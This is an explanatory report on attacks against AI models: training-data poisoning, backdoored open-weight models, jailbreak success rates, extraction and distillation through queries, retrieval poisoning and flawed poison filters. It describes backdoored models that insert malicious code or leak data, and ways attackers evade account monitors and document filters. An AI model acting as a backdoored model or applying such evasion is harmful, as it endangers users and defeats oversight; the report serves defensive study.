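Comparing models that saw similar amounts of poison removes most of the difference. The smallest model at a poison share of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw about 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The number of poisoned tokens predicts these results much better than their share does. This agrees with the main finding of Souly and colleagues, although Graf and colleagues did not set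 out to test it.

The same runs give a rough idea of what the 250 comments could do. The comments contain 12,500 tokens, less than half the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tried, and that amount moved the smallest model by three points. A shift of about ten points took some 270,000 tokens. To supply that many, an attacker would need to get 5,400 short comments into the training data, which would take about four million attempts, and the shift would shrink once the developer fine-tuned the model.

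Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. The two largest models kept a shift of between one and three points, small enough to be noise in a test with 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of companies. Poison written as plain prose, the form most like an ordinary comment, had no effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

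Frontier models may not be safe from this attack. Zhang and colleagues planted similar preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters and could still measure them after both fine-tuning and preference tuning. Results for different poison formats also conflict. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on command-writing agents, prose worked far better than imitation conversations. Differences in the later training may explain these conflicts, but no study has compared them.

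### Altering a model instead of its data

Attackers who poison a model directly don't need to get data into someone else's dataset. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code.

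Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, gives more detail and links to her own post on X. She first trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept the new style even when told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The model did so regularly, including on subjects the examples didn't cover. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

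Ten examples is far fewer than the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed, but their agents had a different task, which was to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Antipov mentions no trigger in Paxton-Fear's test, so her model may not have had to learn when to behave normally. A model that regularly writes flawed code is also easier to catch, because users can scan the code with ordinary security tools. Antipov gives no success rate and doesn't name the model, so a closer comparison is difficult.

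In other demonstrations, a specific condition triggers the behaviour. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that behaved normally in every test but inserted malicious code every time someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Antipov also reports that David Kaplan, a researcher at the company Origin, built a model that leaked data through an email tool when it worked on drug development. The leak needed no malicious web page or document because the behaviour was already in the model's parameters.

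The price has fallen since July. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities used AI agents to plant backdoors for under $30 each. The agents did no training and changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's parameters. They targeted five small open-weight models that process both images and text, and the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time.

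### Who checks an uploaded model?

These prices cover making the altered model, but not persuading someone to use it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that an altered model is a new file with a new hash. People who download the official release and check its hash are unaffected.

Many people don't use the official release, though. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that they have been altered to no longer refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Comparing such a model's parameters with the original's would not be enough to expose a backdoor, because they are supposed to differ.

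There is little public evidence that model repositories would catch a backdoored model. *Exploiting trust in open source AI*, by the security vendor TrendAI, describes the vetting on Hugging Face and GitHub as minimal. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, the security company HiddenLayer found in May 2026 that even the top trending repository on Hugging Face contained a program that stole information from users' computers. A virus scanner has some chance of recognising ordinary malware packaged with a model like this, but a backdoor in the parameters is harder to detect because it is only a slightly different set of numbers.

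Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect such changes, and calls for independent auditors and records of where models come from. flyingpenguin replies that an open-weight model at least gives auditors something to examine, whereas the provider of a closed model can replace it without telling anyone. Both are right about part of the problem, since access to the parameters makes inspection possible but not reliable. Companies are still working on practical tools, including the scanner that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) aims to make possible.

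Semgrep also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring if, as the company argues, the tools to find such poison don't yet exist.

The published costs below are not directly comparable, because some are for getting poisoned data into a training set and others are only for producing an altered model that nobody has yet downloaded.

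| Route | Access needed | Published cost | Main obstacle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains in image datasets | Ownership of the domains | $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M | Affects only later downloads, and hash checks block it | Carlini and colleagues |
| Wikipedia snapshots | Ability to edit articles | No price; about 6.5% of well-timed edits get in | Moderators, editing limits and bans | Carlini and colleagues |
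| Comments on web pages | Ability to post on many sites | No price; about 190,000 attempts for 250 inclusions | Moderation, page filters and the small amount of text | Graf and colleagues |
| Web advertisements | An advertiser's account | No price | The text never reaches the training data | Graf and colleagues |
| Further training of an open-weight model | A copy of the model and computing power | Under $100 and about an hour | Getting people to use the altered copy | Antipov |
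| Direct editing of an open-weight model | A copy of the model and a capable AI agent | Under $30 per backdoor | Getting people to use the altered copy | Faisal |

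## Tests on deployed models: what outsiders can do with queries alone

An attacker who works through queries needs only an account, and doesn't have to get anything into a training set or persuade anyone to download an altered model. A query to a commercial model usually costs a few cents or less, while one rehearsal of Hu and colleagues' pretraining attack costs a little under $4,000. A program can send the queries, revise them after each refusal and keep running overnight.

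A single query looks much like ordinary use. A question about a software flaw may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it. One success can be worth far more than the attempts it took, because wording that gets past a model's refusals once often works for other requests and other users.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

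1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. For any small success rate p, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a defender who halves p only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's models now resist prompt injection, or instructions hidden in outside content, in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. This is an 18-fold cut in the failure rate. At the new rate, 300 independent attempts would still have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

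Real attempts aren't independent, though. Success depends on the request as well as luck, and some requests may never work however often the attacker repeats them. The table gives three hypothetical cases in which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| Where the 1% comes from | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on each attempt | 1% | 14% | 95% |
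| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor behaved more like the middle row, because its successes came from a small group of requests. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better on later attempts, at least until the provider closes the account or fixes the weakness.

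A success rate over a fixed number of attempts is more useful than a rate for one attempt. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 prompt injections aimed at agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. If every scenario had been equally hard, those figures would imply single-attempt rates of about 2.1% and 0.6%, but the scenarios surely differed, so the real single-attempt averages were probably higher.

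OpenAI also tests its models against automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. It counts a model as robust only if none of the attacks gets harmful help from it. This is a suitable measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### How long experts need to get past refusals

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the safeguards of leading models for several years. Its latest overall results are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. They have found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

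Jailbreaking a leading model now takes much longer in some cases. UK AISI measured how long an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. UK AISI credits extra layers of defence, including better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

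Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, reported that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Requests outside the best-defended categories took closer to 10 minutes, so a provider's best figure is a poor guide to the rest of its safeguards.

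Open-weight models were also quick to break. Anyone who holds the parameters can cheaply train the refusals away and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies that others have downloaded. Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

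In the institute's early tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when testers ran the same basic attacks five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Seven hours of expert work is real progress compared with that.

The times have not kept rising in every area since then. OpenAI reports that in 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. This can't be compared directly with the earlier seven hours, because the test covered a different kind of misuse. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

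In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the number of queries and how many of them the provider notices are better measures of an attack's difficulty than hours of expert time. Adaptive attackers have defeated most published defences.

An ordinary outsider would usually need longer than these testers. For one round of biological testing, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policies and its safety monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could examine the others separately. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but a novice who copies a published jailbreak may need hardly any time.

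These tests prove that a way past the refusals exists, but they don't show how often anyone uses one or whether that person could do anything with the answer. UK AISI itself cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow.

### Stronger refusals and their price

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses far more of the attacks that worked on the company's earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the improvement for cyberattacks, and the system card covers four other categories. The figures below are the shares of jailbreak attempts each model refused.

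| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, which could therefore be expected to score low. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style. The tests also left out the monitors that protect the public product, so an outsider would face those as well as the model's own refusals.

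OpenAI's own searches still found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and the company then addressed those jailbreaks. One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 processor-hours on the tested model, which would cost $200,000 to $400,000 at one or two dollars an hour. That excludes the models that wrote the attacks. An attacker could spend less, since OpenAI was looking for as many weaknesses as it could find. But its testers also had an advantage over outsiders, because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

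Stricter safeguards also block some legitimate users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Recovering training text and parameters

Queries can also recover information that the provider did not mean to release. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but chatbots rarely repeat it in normal conversation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a kind of request that made ChatGPT stop replying conversationally and output memorised text.

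To check that the output was memorised, the researchers compared it with roughly ten terabytes of public web text and counted only passages that matched it for at least 50 consecutive tokens. With about $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, or about two cents each. Some contained people's contact details. The comparison missed any memorised text that was not in their collection, so the true number was probably higher.

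The researchers told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI later blocked requests of that kind, but the memorised passages were still in the model's parameters, so a different request might extract them.

A few months later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the parameters themselves, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their method relies on the last step of the network's calculation,

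z = Wh.

Here h is a list of d numbers inside the network, W is a matrix of parameters, and z contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while d may be only one or two thousand. The scores for different prompts can therefore vary in at most d independent directions. Anyone who can collect more than d full lists of scores can count those directions to find d, the width of the network.

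An outsider can also recover W from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, the pair WA and A⁻¹h gives the same scores as W and h, so an outsider can't distinguish the two pairs with any number of queries.

Researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering the final layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features of their services that had exposed the scores used in the attack. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, so it would not have given an attacker a working copy of the model.

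### Copying abilities

A competitor can copy much of what a model can do without having its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes an extraction attack when an outsider does it through queries that the provider forbids.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models in this way, together using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used services that resell it.

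| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | What led Anthropic to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers | Request data that pointed to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use and vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

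In some requests, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed response, which a developer can use to train a model to reason. They also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that its grades could serve as rewards in another model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

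Anthropic doesn't estimate what the campaigns cost. At $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost about $240,000. Coding agents also read a lot of text, which would raise the bill, while resold or stolen access might lower it. The copier must also pay to train its own model.

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026, Google described a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini model, and said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

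By September, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of news coverage, put one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. The rise from 28 million could mean that the copying had grown, that Anthropic had become better at finding it, or that the two figures cover different periods and accounts.

The accusations rest mostly on records that only the provider can see. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping copies, and it used its February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But it gave specific grounds for naming each developer, and it says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in September the US National Security Agency and other agencies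 accused six Chinese companies of the practice. That strengthens the case, unless the agencies were relying on the same company records.

When TechInformed reported the February accusations, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly or answered requests for comment, which is not evidence for or against the claims.

Anthropic says the accused developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much a model improved after training on the answers. EconoTimes adds that the disclosures don't show how widespread distillation is among Chinese developers.

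### What the provider can see

Query attacks leave records with the model's provider, an advantage that victims of web poisoning rarely have. The provider can see how often an account sends requests, how it pays, where its traffic comes from and how many of its requests the safeguards block, including the hundreds of failures that may precede a success.

OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model that reads those messages and can block the answer. Accounts that collect enough warnings get a further automated review, and sometimes a human one. Repeated attempts to build a cyberattack can count against an account even if no single request would. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, or suspend it. OpenAI has also increased the amount of context its monitors examine for accounts that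 it considers high-risk.

This works best when the attacker keeps to one session, account or product. OpenAI's own list of threats includes users who divide harmful work into permissible steps and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. Linking the steps can be difficult even for a provider that holds all the records. OpenAI has a separate monitor that checks for agents exceeding their instructions. Some requests reach it without anything identifying their conversation, so it can check each of them but can't connect them.

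A made-up example shows why an attacker is harder to catch when using many accounts. Suppose a monitor flags one hostile attempt in ten. If an attacker makes 300 attempts from one account, that account will collect about 30 flags, and almost any threshold would catch it. If the attacker makes one attempt from each of 300 accounts, about 30 accounts will have one flag each. Now suppose the monitor also wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand. A million ordinary conversations would produce 1,000 false flags, and the attacker's 30 would be only about 3% of all flags.

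The provider then has to find something the accounts share. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Repetition in the requests was another clue. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic describes receiving tens of thousands of variations on one such request from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

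Resellers make these links harder to find. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks of ordinary work. Moonshot's accounts also used several kinds of access, which made them look less like a single operation.

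Copying a model is easier to spot than getting past its refusals. A copier needs a huge number of answers on a few valuable subjects, and that concentration is visible in the total traffic even if every account looks normal. Getting one forbidden answer may take only a few hundred attempts, or a single attempt with a working jailbreak. The large copying campaigns that providers have disclosed are therefore probably the kind of query attack they are best at noticing.

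Closer monitoring also causes problems for honest users. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement coarse and accepts that it will flag some legitimate security work. It offers wider access to researchers who verify their identity. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

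Providers cannot recognise some of this work from the queries they receive. ClawBeat reports that the accused developers also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so the original queries came from real customers. An attacker can also practise on a downloaded open-weight model and try only the most promising inputs on the commercial one. Most of the failed attempts would then happen on the attacker's own computer, where the commercial provider could not count them.

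## Live trials on assistants that search: false pages and poisoned document stores

Many assistants search the web or a company's own files before they answer. The software turns the user's question into one or more searches, fetches a handful of documents, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who gets the software to fetch a false document can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. This attack is called retrieval poisoning.

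The attack has to get past the search and then past the model:

P(false answer) = P(document is retrieved) × P(answer follows the document once retrieved).

Neither step involves training, so a false page can start working as soon as a search engine has indexed it. It stops working when it disappears or better pages outrank it. Data poisoning is slower, because a page published today can affect only models trained later. But deleting the page after training doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

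### An invented champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist and put himself first. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of the result. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

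Germain describes a second test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had written another article, about invented traffic officers who hula-hoop. The interviewer searched for the subject as they talked, and Google's AI Overview named two of the officers. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider was less successful when she wrote an article to try to take Germain's hot-dog-eating title. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because his BBC report and several blogs had already mentioned it, even though the BBC report said it was false.

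This is about the easiest case an attacker could choose, because nobody else had written about the subject. Any search for it would find Germain's page and nothing to contradict it. Notopoulos faced competition, and that attempt failed. Germain also doesn't say how many times he asked each chatbot, so the trial shows that the attack works but not how often.

The chatbots probably searched the live web, as *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) explains. Schneier's title calls the attack poisoning of training data, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* blames companies for scraping the web to feed their models, but one day is far too short for a new page to affect a model through training.

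Gizmodo's own follow-up supports the same conclusion. Soon after the BBC report, Google's overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called Germain's title misinformation. Gizmodo inferred that the companies had updated their systems. They may have, but by then the same searches would have found the BBC report and coverage of it, which could have corrected the answers without an update.

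Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. The one documented change is to Google's spam policy. Google added no new rules but clarified on 15 May 2026 that the policy covers AI answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). It now lists attempts to manipulate those answers as spam, and sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google enforced the policy with a spam update in June, but nobody has published a test of whether Germain's trick has become harder.

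### Subjects with more competition

On a popular subject, an attacker can add text to a page that already ranks highly in search results instead of trying to outrank it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* on research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. On subjects such as investment advice and restaurants, the agents kept returning to the same pages on sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page led agents to retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports.

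Search Engine Journal describes the second range as a share of the sessions that had retrieved the page. If that is right, the planted text reached between 22% and 39% of all reports. The researchers used three open-source agents and simulated the altered pages without changing the live web. They also measured how often commercial research tools cite pages that anyone can write on, but did not attack those tools. The figure for Gemini was 12.1%, and OpenAI's tool cited such pages much less often.

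Leaving out all such pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. The planted advice was thirteen words long and looked much like any other comment, and neither screening pages with a language model nor checking the finished report for unsupported claims stopped the attack without lowering the reports' quality.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

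In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in 18.22%. In 56 answers they linked to Pravda articles that spread the false claims.

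Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, using four separate sessions of each chatbot per country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another 2026 audit by the British think tank Demos covered claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified those claims.

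The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention.

| Audit | Chatbots or models | Answers | What the questions covered | Answers repeating the claims |
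|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 450 | 15 Pravda claims, each asked in three ways | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | 13 questions on Pravda claims | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 5 | 3,000 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | 2 | 256 | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news on Ukraine | Under 10%, even on the narratives |

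### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap comes from the questions asked. A third of NewsGuard's were attempts to get misinformation out of the chatbot, and some included instructions for getting around its safeguards. The answers to these questions show what a propagandist could obtain rather than what an ordinary reader would see. Greene and Shapiro found the lowest rates on normal questions about Ukraine.

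The results also depend on how answers are scored. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard lumped repeated claims together with claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules only partly support this. They count an answer that classifies the claim as misinformation as a refutation, but they count one that repeats the claim with a warning to be cautious as misinformation. Such a choice can change the result substantially. In GDI's figures, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of answers but presented it as true in only 28% of those, or about 20% of all answers. Mistral Large, the second model, presented it as true in about 34% of all answers.

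NewsGuard's follow-up, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims, which includes answers that failed to address the claim. The comparable March figure is about 52%, not 34%.

The small audits also contain less information than their answer counts suggest. Alyukov and colleagues asked each question 32 times, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so the 5% figure is effectively based on 13 questions. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Microsoft's Copilot provided almost all the links to Pravda sites, usually in answers that did not support the false claim.

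### Empty subjects

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause is mostly "data voids", subjects on which good sources are scarce. A chatbot that searches for such a subject uses whatever it finds. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 to questions that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. Apparently, none of the 96 answers to the researchers' three questions about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda sites.

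GDI's results support this. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, a claim that GDI says is false and that appears only on Russian state-aligned sites. In one answer, Mistral said yes without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, its answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to presenting it as settled fact.

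Data voids explain why an attack works, but not whether anyone intended it. Germain exploited one deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do the same but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, also attributed the problem to data voids a few months later, in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The two sides agree more about the mechanism than the argument over "grooming" suggests. They still disagree about how often ordinary users will encounter the result, and Greene and Shapiro's much larger sample supports the sceptics on that question.

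Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the claims (10 answers against 13, too few to tell). NewsGuard had warned that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories are also available from the original sources.

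### Has anything got into the models?

NewsGuard says in its introduction that Pravda infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", but later in the audit it also discusses the saturation of training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) turned this into a claim about training alone. The 56 answers with links are good evidence of retrieval. An answer without a link could come from training, a guess or an uncited search, and GDI found Claude using one kind of search that produced no citations.

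The evidence against training as the source of false claims is also weaker than it looks. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links on all sorts of questions. But a model that had absorbed a false claim in training could repeat it without searching, so counting links can't settle whether training played a role.

A better test switches search off, as the Institute of the Estonian Language did when it asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages about Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models did best and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. Even with search off, a bad answer might come from ordinary Russian news in the training data rather than deliberate poisoning. To isolate the network's effect, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without its articles. Some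 developers have acted without that evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Pravda sites from its training data.

### Filters that recognise the test

Companies also connect assistants to private document stores, where an attacker might be a supplier or customer whose text ends up in the files. The main published defence is a filter that checks each retrieved document before the model reads it. Many such filters have near-perfect scores, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that the poisoned text used to test them was often easy to recognise.

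Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations. In eight, the poisoned passages contained the exact question that the attacker was targeting. This pattern comes from a well-known attack called PoisonedRAG, whose code puts the question in front of every passage. Ordinary documents rarely contain a user's question word for word, so a filter can score well on these evaluations just by looking for the question. In five others, the poison stood out by its length or by repetition. For another six, Kumar and Sahaym could not tell how the researchers had built the poison.

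They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, so the deletion barely weakened the attack. RAGuard, the best published content filter they rebuilt, missed 76.3% of the poisoned passages, up from 19.1% before the deletion. On a collection of medical documents, a filter that only counted words caught all the poisoned passages with no false alarms.

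Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the setting the filter would use in practice. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little, because a filter can catch all the poison by removing everything. The first stage of a filter called TrustRAG missed less than 1% of the poison in a financial collection, but it also removed 66.5% of the clean documents, which might include the only clean source on a thinly covered subject.

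### Good ranking, bad decisions

A filter gives each document a suspicion score s and removes it if s is at least some threshold t. Researchers often judge the scores by a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a random poisoned document scores higher than a random clean one (ties count as half):

AUROC = P(s of poisoned > s of clean), whereas miss rate = P(s of poisoned < t).

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. Suppose every clean document scores below 0.1, every poisoned one scores between 0.2 and 0.4, and the filter blocks only documents that score above 0.5. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the filter lets every poisoned document through.

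Kumar and Sahaym trained their own filter, with a similar result. It separated poisoned medical documents from clean ones perfectly until they made the poisoned documents just as long.

| Filter and poison | AUROC | Poison missed at the filter's own threshold | Poison missed if 5% false positives are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, question included | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
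| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, original length | About 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, normal length | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |

Their filter had the same AUROC on the harder poison as RAGuard had on the easy poison, yet it missed nearly all of the harder poison. A lower threshold would restore much of its performance but would also wrongly remove one clean document in 20. Changing the threshold would not help RAGuard, which had lost much of its ability to distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones.

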